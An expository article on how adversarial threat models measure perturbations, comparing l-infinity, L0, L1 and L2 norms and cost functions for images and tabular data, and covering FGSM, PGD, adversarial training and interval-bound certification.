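# Distance metrics in adversarial threat models, from the l-infinity norm to costs for tabular data

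## Threat models, norms and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the most familiar case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a classifier that had recognised the animal now names a different one. Models that read rows of a table, such as a bank's fraud detector or a credit scorer, have the same weakness. Calling a model robust means little without specifying which alterations are allowed, because an attacker who may change everything can replace the input with a different one.

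Most researchers choose a way to measure the distance between the altered input and the original, set a maximum, and count only the alterations within it. For images, the usual measure is the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Tabular data, whose columns differ in meaning and type, have no such obvious measure, and researchers have tried many substitutes.

### What a threat model fixes

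A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Some attackers want any error, while others want a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to classify the malware as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless file. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the whole model, including its parameters (a white-box attack), to only the model's answers to queries (a black-box attack). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that even researchers with no security purpose need a threat model, because without one no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cautions that the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical and may bear no relation to real attackers.

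The distance belongs to the part about what the attacker may change. Write x for the original input, y for its true label, f for the model and D for the distance. All altered versions x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε make up the perturbation set. The number ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest distance or cost that the attacker may spend on one input. An x′ in the set is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y, and an attack is a procedure that searches the set for one. Carlini and colleagues give one common definition of robustness as the worst-case loss under the budget:

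average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here the loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker tries to reach the inner maximum, and the defender wants the average to be low. Adversarial training targets this average directly by training the model on inputs that an attack has altered. The attack is usually PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly takes a step to raise the loss and projects the result back into the perturbation set. Other attacks have no budget and look for the smallest change that causes an error. The average of those smallest distances then measures robustness.

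Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test inputs correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 30 of those 80. Robust accuracy is then 50%, while the attack's success rate, counted over the 80, is 37.5%. The two figures add up to 100% only if the attack starts from correctly classified inputs alone and both figures are computed over those inputs, as Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review*.

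Measured robust accuracy also tends to overstate a model's robustness. The inner maximum is usually infeasible to compute exactly, so a stronger attack may find errors that the first one missed. A certificate instead guarantees, either by proof or with a stated high probability, that no point in the perturbation set changes the prediction. The guarantee does not extend outside that set, so its value depends on how well D and ε were chosen.

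### Four measures of a change

Let δ = x′ − x be the change, with one entry δᵢ for each of the n coordinates. A norm ball is the set of all points whose distance from x under a given norm is at most the budget.

- L0 is the number of coordinates with δᵢ ≠ 0. In the plane, with a budget of 1, its ball is a cross: the horizontal and the vertical line through x, both running on without end.
- L1 is |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|. Its ball is a diamond in the plane and an octahedron in three dimensions, with the corners on the axes.
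- L2 is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean length. Its ball is a disc or a solid sphere.
- l-infinity is the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|. Its ball is a square or a cube with sides parallel to the axes, and in any number of dimensions a box.

The shapes determine how a change can spread across coordinates. In the l-infinity box, each coordinate can move by up to ε, however much the others move. In the L1 and L2 balls, all coordinates share one budget. L0 limits how many coordinates move but not how far. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change should double its norm, but the number of changed coordinates stays the same. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, observe that attacks have broadly converged on L0, L2 and l-infinity.

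A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every number by 8/255, the l-infinity distance is 8/255, about 0.031, the L2 distance is √3,072 × 8/255, about 1.74, and the L1 distance is 3,072 × 8/255, about 96. If the attacker instead only turns a single black pixel white, three values change by 1 each, so the l-infinity distance is 1, the L2 distance is √3, about 1.73, and the L1 distance is 3.

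The white pixel and the faint haze over the whole picture are almost the same size in L2. The pixel is about 32 times as large as the haze in l-infinity, but only about 1/32 as large in L1. A budget of 0.1 or 1 is therefore meaningless unless the norm is specified.

### The same norms on a loan application

A row in a loan dataset might hold an income of 60,000, an age of 40 and the employment status "employed". Before applying a norm, one has to turn these values into numbers on comparable scales. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which compares five attacks on eleven datasets, follows common practice by rescaling each numeric column to run from 0 to 1 and one-hot encoding the categories. One-hot encoding gives each category its own coordinate, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise, so "employed" becomes (1, 0, 0), "self-employed" (0, 1, 0) and "unemployed"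 (0, 0, 1).

When features are scaled by their range, an l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows income to change by 20,000 in either direction if incomes in the data run from 0 to 200,000. If ages run from 20 to 80, age can change by six years at the same time. Dividing income by its standard deviation instead, say 25,000, reduces the allowed change to 2,500, an eighth as much, although only the preprocessing has changed. Scaling by the range is also sensitive to outliers. One applicant with an income of two million would raise the allowed change from 20,000 to 200,000 for everybody.

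| Change to the row | L0 | L1 | L2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 20,000, divided by the range | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Income up 20,000, divided by the standard deviation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Income up 20,000 and age up six years, both divided by the range | 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| Employed to self-employed, one-hot | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

Switching category moves one coordinate from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. An attacker cannot make this change any smaller, and it is the largest move the scale permits, so any l-infinity budget below 1 rules it out. In L1, with income scaled by its range, the switch is as large as an income change of 400,000, twice the whole range. With income scaled by its standard deviation, it is as large as a change of 50,000. Nobody chose these equivalences; they result from the encoding. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks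 for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting problem for L2, where the budget either all but forbids changes of category or is so large that the numeric columns can move much too far. Numbering the categories 0, 1, 2 does not solve this, because it puts "unemployed" twice as far from "employed" as "self-employed" is.

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) tested PGD and the simpler fast gradient sign method (FGSM, a single step of full size in every coordinate) with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. On three datasets with categorical features, neither attack changed anyone's sex, race or marital status. They could not have, because the budget was too small. At 0.3, the coordinate for "employed" can fall from 1 to 0.7 and the one for "self-employed" can rise from 0 to 0.3, so picking the largest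 coordinate still gives "employed". Changing the category would require a budget above 0.5. DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small L2 change and has no cap, changed race in 648 of 6,513 rows of the Adult census dataset and marital status in 1,096 when its target was a neural network.

*TabAttackBench* seems to contradict this, since PGD altered about half of the categorical features there at a nominal budget of 0.3. Fractional shifts like those just described could partly explain this result. But on Adult, which has 105 coordinates after encoding, He and colleagues report an L2 distance of 4.42 for PGD against one model. Moving every coordinate by the full 0.3 would give a distance of only 3.07. Those runs probably exceeded the budget, so they are weak evidence that an l-infinity attack can handle categorical features.

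The researchers chose the benchmark's ε of 0.3 by raising ε step by step to 1, noting where each attack's success rate stopped climbing, and taking the most frequent of these values. On the loan row, 0.3 corresponds to 60,000 of income. The procedure finds the budget at which attacks work, but the 0.3 it produced is not evidence that an applicant could misstate income by that much.

Even the ranking of attacks depends on the measure. In the 2024 experiments on Adult with logistic regression, FGSM's changes averaged 0.30 in l-infinity, against 0.41 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change. He and colleagues also divided each numeric change by its column's standard deviation and summed the results, because a change of a given size is easier to notice in a column whose values vary little. On that measure the order reversed, with FGSM at 2.49 and Carlini–Wagner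 at 1.58.

### Metrics and costs

A function D is a metric if it meets four conditions. The distance from a point to itself is zero, and the distance between two different points is positive. The distance is the same in both directions (symmetry). Going through a third point is never shorter than going directly, so D(x, z) ≤ D(x, w) + D(w, z) (the triangle inequality). L1, L2 and l-infinity give metrics, and so does L0, which counts the entries in which two rows differ. The first three are true norms, and under them distance depends only on the difference between two rows, so a rise in income from 20,000 to 40,000 covers the same distance as one from 160,000 to 180,000.

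A cost function assigns a cost to each change an attacker can make, and it has to satisfy fewer conditions than a metric. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, require only that the cost is never negative and is zero exactly when nothing changes. They explicitly drop symmetry. For example, an applicant can understate income by leaving out a side job, whereas overstating it may take a forged payslip. The triangle inequality can fail too. If a bank asks for documents only when a stated income jumps by more than 10,000, one step of 16,000 may cost more than two steps of 8,000. Some real changes are presumably free, which would violate the requirement that only making no change has zero cost. A cost function also doesn't need categories to be encoded as numbers, because the cost of switching between them can be specified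 directly.

An asymmetric cost still defines a perturbation set, but the set is not symmetric around the original input. With the same budget, an attacker might be able to lower the stated income by 30,000 but raise it by only 2,000.

Neither a metric nor a cost ensures that the altered row could exist. Researchers therefore define a feasible set, the rows that obey the rules of the domain, and require the altered row to be in that set as well as within the budget. In the 2024 experiments, DeepFool had no such restriction. In one record from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, it changed the age from 80 to 18 and left the age group at "greater than 45".

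### Three jobs for one number

Researchers use a distance to keep a change unnoticed, to keep the true label fixed, or to measure the attacker's effort. They often don't specify which purpose they intend.

Imperceptibility has a fairly clear meaning for a photograph, because people can look at it. Kireev and colleagues doubt that it has one for a payment. They ask whether changing the amount from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. They also question whether imperceptibility matters, since a fraudster who raises the amount to $2,000 and still passes the detector has done more damage, however visible the change.

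The true label determines whether a changed prediction is an error. Carlini and colleagues note that the standard definition assumes small changes under D leave the true class unchanged, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues show how easily this assumption fails for tabular data. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters one column, an L0 distance of 1 if one counts columns rather than one-hot coordinates, but the bank would then be right to refuse the loan.

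Kireev and colleagues use distance primarily to measure the attacker's effort. They do not require the true label to stay the same, because they count any feasible row that gets past the model within the attacker's budget as a threat. Whether that is right seems to depend on whether the row records a fact or only a claim. An applicant who finds a job and then gets the loan has not attacked the bank, while one who falsely claims to have a job has deceived it. Both applicants produce the same row, so no distance between rows can separate the two cases. Telling them apart requires knowing which columns the bank verifies.

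On images the l-infinity norm can plausibly do the first two jobs at once, and the attacker's effort hardly matters. Sheatsley and colleagues call the budget self-imposed, and for an attacker who edits a file, moving a pixel by 9/255 is no harder than moving it by 8/255. They add that researchers dispute whether these norms are meaningful outside images, or even for images. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are highly limited, but argue that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. That argument is persuasive for images, since nearly any small shift of the pixel values gives another valid image. For tabular data it needs a further premise, because the l-infinity ball around a loan row contains applicants who are 70% employed and 30% self-employed, and an error on one of them does not show that the model errs on any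 row a person could submit.

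## The original argument for l-infinity, from pixel precision

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they measured changes to an image with the L2 norm rather than l-infinity. They took an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label, and looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm that made the network assign that label to x + r. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped.

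They reported the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a typical change per value. For AlexNet, a large photo classifier, this averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. On MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused that network no errors.

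Szegedy and colleagues expected a network to ignore such changes because tiny changes to an image do not normally alter what it shows. They gave no particular reason for measuring the changes in L2 and no rule for how small a change has to be.

### Changes too small to record

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used pixel precision to argue for both the l-infinity norm and a limit on the size of the perturbation. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 levels, so they discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest. If two inputs differ by less than this in every pixel, there is no good reason for a classifier to treat them differently. For problems with well-separated classes, a classifier should therefore give x and x + δ the same label whenever the l-infinity norm of δ is below ε, where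 ε is small enough for the sensor or file format to discard.

The argument leads to l-infinity because a camera rounds each pixel separately. Small changes to all the pixels at once can therefore go unrecorded, and the set of these changes is a box. An L2 ball large enough to contain the box also includes changes that any camera would record. For a colour image with 3,072 values and a box of half-width 1/255, the ball needs a radius of √3,072/255, about 0.22, which would let an attacker move a single value by 55 levels.

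### The best attack on a linear model

What makes the box dangerous is how much an attacker can do inside it. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, so a change δ moves its output by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose the attacker wants the output to rise. Under an l-infinity budget the coordinates move independently, so the attacker can maximise every term on its own. The best choice is δᵢ = ε where the weight is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the output rises by

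ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, the best change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the output rises by 0.35.

If the n weights have an average magnitude of m, the rise is εmn. The l-infinity size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with n. With ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01, the rise is 0.12 for an image with 3,072 values and 10.5 for a 299 by 299 pixel colour image, which has 268,203 values. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. The rise is proportional to n only if the average weight magnitude doesn't shrink as inputs are added. If the L2 norm of the weights is fixed, their L1 norm, and therefore the rise, grows at most in proportion to √n, which is slower but still unbounded.

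Random noise changes the output far less because its terms mostly cancel. If each δᵢ is equally likely to be ε or −ε, the output typically changes by about ε times the L2 norm of the weights. For 784 weights of equal size, that is 1/28 of the change caused by the best attack.

The norm also determines the direction of the attack. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses L2, under which the best change is proportional to the weights, so inputs with larger weights change more. In the three-weight example, the best change within an L2 budget of 0.1 raises the output by 0.23. *Partial differential equation regularization for supervised machine learning* (2019) gives the general rule that the greatest rise is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. L1 is the dual of l-infinity, and L2 is its own dual.

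### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights, but near any given input its loss behaves roughly like a linear function, and the gradient plays the part of the weights. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which says how fast the loss J rises as that pixel gets brighter. Putting it into the linear solution gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

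Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the true label. The attacker computes the gradient with one pass of backpropagation, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel by exactly ε in the direction of its sign. The sign function ties the attack to l-infinity. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) omits it from the formula, so the attack as printed there steps along the gradient itself, which is the best direction under L2.

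For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method finds a point with the highest loss anywhere in the l-infinity box. For a deep network, it assumes that the loss stays close to linear across the whole box. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this likely because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train.

The best-known demonstration in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" changes GoogLeNet's classification of a single photograph with ε = 0.007, which is one 8-bit level on GoogLeNet's input scale. The paper's error rates come from smaller datasets, mainly MNIST but also CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. The models tested include softmax classifiers, which are linear models with several classes, and maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The paper also tests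 RBF networks, which respond only to inputs close to a learned centre.

| Model and data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training, MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
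| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without an attack, the logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of its 3s and 7s. The RBF row supports the linear explanation, since the RBF network is the only model in the table that does not behave linearly, and it assigned almost no confidence to its mistakes. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is measured on the scale of the preprocessed data, not in units of pixel brightness. That data has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

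Because the attack needs only one gradient, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it during training, which had been impractical with the optimisation used by Szegedy and colleagues. They gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and on its attacked version, and recomputed the attack as the network changed. For logistic regression, this amounts to subtracting ε times the L1 norm of the weights from the model's margin, the amount by which it favours the right class. This resembles an L1 penalty on the weights, except that the effect fades once the margin is large. The difference mattered on MNIST, where adversarial training of maxout networks worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and left training error above 5%.

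Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, and a larger network trained this way misclassified an average of only 0.78% of clean test digits. Training with random noise of the same l-infinity size still left error under attack at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. But the 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack used in training. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) acknowledges that attacks using more computation could break the resulting model, and the multi-step attack PGD later became the usual test.

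### How far the precision argument reaches

The precision argument covers only changes smaller than one level per pixel. A budget of 0.25 is 64 levels, and the 8/255 that later became common on CIFAR-10 is still eight times that limit. Every MNIST result in the table therefore needs another justification.

Strictly applied, the argument also rules out adversarial examples stored as 8-bit image files. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one level in some pixel value, so the only file within a budget below 1/255 is the original. An attack within that budget works only if the model accepts unrounded numbers. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues mention that some changes that fool a model with 32-bit inputs are too small for 8 bits to record. The GoogLeNet demonstration is just over the limit, since it changes pixel values by one full level, which an 8-bit file can record.

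For large photographs, this hardly weakens the conclusion. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rounded their altered images to whole levels before counting an attack as a success. Against Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, their l-infinity attack produced some wrong label for each of 1,000 images with an average budget of 0.004, or one level. They write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any label they want, but their averages for chosen labels are somewhat higher than one level, at 0.006 for a random label and 0.01 for the least likely one. Still, a change of one or two levels is very close to the precision that Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind.

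The precision argument doesn't extend to MNIST, where Carlini and Wagner needed a change of 0.16 on average, about 41 levels, to reach a random wrong label. No camera discards that much. Goodfellow and colleagues defend their 0.25 on other grounds in a footnote. MNIST pixels are almost all close to 0 or 1 and stand for "no ink" or "ink". A change of up to 0.25 leaves a blank pixel below 0.25 and an inked one above 0.75, so a reader can still tell which is which, and they report that people read such digits without difficulty. This is a good argument for MNIST, but it depends on pixels standing for ink or no ink, so it doesn't apply to photographs, where mid-greys carry information.

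The precision argument wouldn't even give a single ε for a table. If the bank in the loan example records income in whole dollars and age in whole years, the precision is 1/200,000 of the range for income and 1/60 for age. An ε small enough for income would be over 3,000 times too strict for age. Employment status has no precision in this sense, because no change of category is too small to record.

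Other researchers soon questioned the norm for images as well. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* objects that the size of a change to a human observer depends on how many pixels change, not just on the largest change to any one pixel, though it considers the point of little practical importance. The objection doesn't apply to changes smaller than one pixel level, because the precision argument is about what a file can store, not what a person can see. It is stronger for changes of 64 levels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) treats both l-infinity and L2 as proxies for whether a change is perceptible and whether it alters the class. It uses L2, and takes as its scale the average distance from a training point to the nearest one of the opposite class.

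### Defending the max norm by its labels

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow returned to the choice of norm in a 2016 chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, which Carlini and Wagner credit with the claim that l-infinity is the optimal metric. Goodfellow's lectures from these years give a case for the max norm that doesn't involve pixel precision. His 2016 slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, show three changes to a digit, each with an L2 length of 3.96. One turns it into a different digit, one turns it into something that isn't a digit, and one adds random noise that leaves it readable. According to the slides, 3.96 is small and 7 is typical, which matches the length of a change that moves all 784 pixels by 0.25. An L2 budget large enough to allow that change therefore also allows changes to the true label.

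In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow explains that researchers copy the label of a nearby image so that they can test a classifier on unlabelled inputs. A good norm allows this over as large a region as possible. He explicitly rejects imperceptibility as the reason for keeping the changes small. To compare norms, he shows the closest pair of MNIST digits with different labels under each one, alongside a 4 with uniform random noise added. He leaves out the 1s because many of them look like 7s.

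| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair in L0 (3 and 7) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| Closest pair in L1 (7 and 9) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Closest pair in L2 (4 and 9) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Closest pair in l-infinity (4 and 9) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 with noise added | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In L0, L1 and L2, the noisy 4 is further from the clean 4 than some 4s are from some 9s. Only l-infinity puts the noisy 4 closer, at a distance of 0.3, compared with at least 0.76 for a real change of digit. According to Goodfellow, this is because the max norm stops an attacker from making large changes to a few pixels, which could erase a stroke or draw a new one.

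The test favours l-infinity, though, because uniform noise is spread evenly over the image. A 4 still looks like a 4 after one blank corner pixel is turned white, but the change measures 1.0 in l-infinity, more than the distance between the closest 4 and 9. In L0, L1 and L2, the altered image is far closer to the original than any other digit is. Goodfellow concedes that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples and says he is mainly arguing against L2. He also limits l-infinity to visual object recognition, suggests that malware research should look at code changes that preserve what a program does, and calls norm balls a toy game for basic research.

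### The case for counting pixels, and a three-way truce

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had instead minimised the number of changed pixels. Their attack finds the pair of pixels whose brightening most raises the target digit's score and lowers the other digits' scores, turns both pixels fully white, and repeats. On MNIST, it made the classifier output the chosen wrong digit 97.1% of the time, and the successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Measured in l-infinity, these changes are up to 1, the largest possible.

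Papernot and colleagues also checked the labels by asking 349 participants on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to name digits. Participants were right on 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. They conclude that humans cannot perceive the changes, which goes too far because participants had to name the digit, not say whether it had been altered. The results are more direct evidence than the 2014 footnote that altered digits usually keep their original label.

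They preferred few changes partly because they expected this to help with inputs other than images, such as malware, where an attacker cannot nudge every feature slightly. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) likewise says that the suitable metric depends on the kind of input. It also wrongly describes the fast gradient sign method as minimising Euclidean distance. For a given L2 length, a step along the gradient itself does more damage to a linear model than a step along its sign.

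Carlini and Wagner write that no metric matches human perception perfectly, and they leave the search for a good one to future work. They built separate attacks for L0, L2 and l-infinity because earlier papers had used those three. They had the most trouble with the l-infinity attack. The max norm penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent would shrink the change to one pixel while the change to another grew, and then do the reverse. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeded.

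All three attacks made the network output a randomly chosen wrong label on every MNIST image tested, with an average distortion of 16 pixels in L0, 1.76 in L2 or 0.16 in l-infinity. They succeeded just as often against defensive distillation, a training method whose designers had claimed security under L0 and l-infinity. Both the undefended and the distilled networks failed under all three norms, so these results gave no reason to prefer one norm over another.

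## CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and how l-infinity became the standard

The failure of defensive distillation left open whether any training method could produce a classifier that withstood a strong attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that got nearly half of its test images right when a multi-step attack could change every pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. Later researchers kept this setup, and CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 became the usual test of robustness for image classifiers.

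### Training against the worst case

Many earlier defences targeted particular known attacks. Mądry and colleagues instead began with the guarantee they wanted and wrote it as a single optimisation problem. With θ for the network's parameters and S for the set of allowed changes, the problem is:

min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This treats the attacker's search for the worst change as an inner problem and adds training as an outer problem. If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, every attack within S fails on it, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a crude, one-step solution to the inner problem.

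The formula works for any set of perturbations S. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set that captures perceptual similarity, and they discussed the choice in only a couple of sentences. They wrote that the l-infinity ball had recently been studied as "a natural notion for adversarial perturbations", citing Goodfellow and colleagues but not repeating the argument from pixel precision. They left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

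### PGD step by step

To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used PGD. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves a point to the nearest one in the perturbation set. The whole attack runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point in the box around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
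3. Move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the box to the box's edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2 levels each. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, so it may range from 92 to 108, and brightening it always raises the loss. If it starts at 95, the seven steps take it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If it starts at 92, it only reaches 106, because seven steps cover 14 levels and the box is 16 levels wide. When they later tested other budgets, they took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which is enough to cross the box from any starting point.

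In training, they ran this attack on each batch of images and updated the network on the altered images alone. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, gives a reason to expect this to work. For a smooth loss, the gradient at the attacker's best point also gives a direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't hold here, since these networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. With seven attack steps, each update of the network needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

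The extra steps make a large difference. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and tested each version on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images did better on FGSM images than on clean ones because it had learned to recognise the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces. PGD fooled it every time. Network size also mattered. A network a tenth as wide, also trained on PGD images, reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under PGD.

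### Evidence that the inner problem is tractable

The 45.8% figure is meaningful only if PGD comes close to the true inner maximum. A neural network's loss has many local maxima, and PGD, which only climbs uphill, could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each image, for five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, even though the points PGD reached were about as far apart as random points in the box. The box seems to contain many different adversarial examples of almost equal strength, so an attacker doesn't need to find the single best one.

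Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledge that the restarts alone can't establish this, because 100,000 runs of one attack may all miss the same isolated peak. Their reported accuracy held up better than most in later tests. In April 2026, their CIFAR-10 model stood at 44.04% on the leaderboard of RobustBench, a benchmark that tests published models with stronger attacks. That was less than two points below the original figure, and the model ranked 79th of 98.

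### What a box makes easy

PGD works with other norms too, but the projection changes. For l-infinity, the projection clips each coordinate independently. Any coordinate that has moved by more than ε goes back to a distance of exactly ε from its original value, and the others stay where they are.

The L2 projection computes the length of the whole change and, if it exceeds the budget ε, multiplies every coordinate by ε divided by that length. The L1 projection is more awkward. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every coordinate and sets any that would pass zero to zero. The amount is chosen so that the remaining sizes add up to the budget, and finding it usually involves sorting the coordinates.

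| Norm and budget | Projection | What (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.2 | Clip each coordinate | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) |
| L2, 0.34 | Shrink all by one factor | (0.30, −0.15, 0.05) |
| L1, 0.5 | Subtract one amount from each size, stopping at zero | (0.4, −0.1, 0) |

Pixel values must also stay between black and white, which confines the image to a second box. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so clipping once to the tighter limits satisfies both constraints exactly. An L2 ball cut off by the pixel limits has a more complicated shape, and scaling then clipping gives an allowed point but not always the nearest one. This makes little difference in practice, and all three projections take little compute compared with a gradient.

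The best step also depends on the norm. Suppose the gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1). Under l-infinity, the steepest step of size α is (α, −α, α), which is the sign rule that Goodfellow and colleagues derived for linear models. Under L2, the steepest step follows the gradient and is about (0.88α, −0.44α, 0.15α). Under L1, the whole step goes into the first coordinate, which has the largest gradient, so an L1 attack that takes the steepest step changes only one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values at a time.

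Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. Gradients can be thousands of times larger for one image than for another, but their signs always produce a step of the same size. For L2 attacks, the researchers got the same benefit by rescaling each step to a fixed length. For PGD, l-infinity therefore saves about one division per step compared with L2, though its advantage over L1 is larger.

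### Passing a box through a network

PGD can only find errors, whereas a certificate has to rule them out, and boxes are convenient for that as well. Interval bounds follow the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take. Suppose each input xᵢ lies within rᵢ of a centre cᵢ. A unit that computes a weighted sum of the inputs then has an output centred on the same weighted sum of the cᵢ, and it can deviate from that centre by at most

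|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |wₙ|rₙ

If every input can move by the same ε, this equals the effect of the best l-infinity attack on a linear model, so the bound is exact for a single unit. Networks usually apply a function that never decreases to this sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Applying that function to both ends of the interval gives the new interval, and the calculation moves on to the next layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class ends up above the highest possible score of every other class, no point in the box can change the prediction. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

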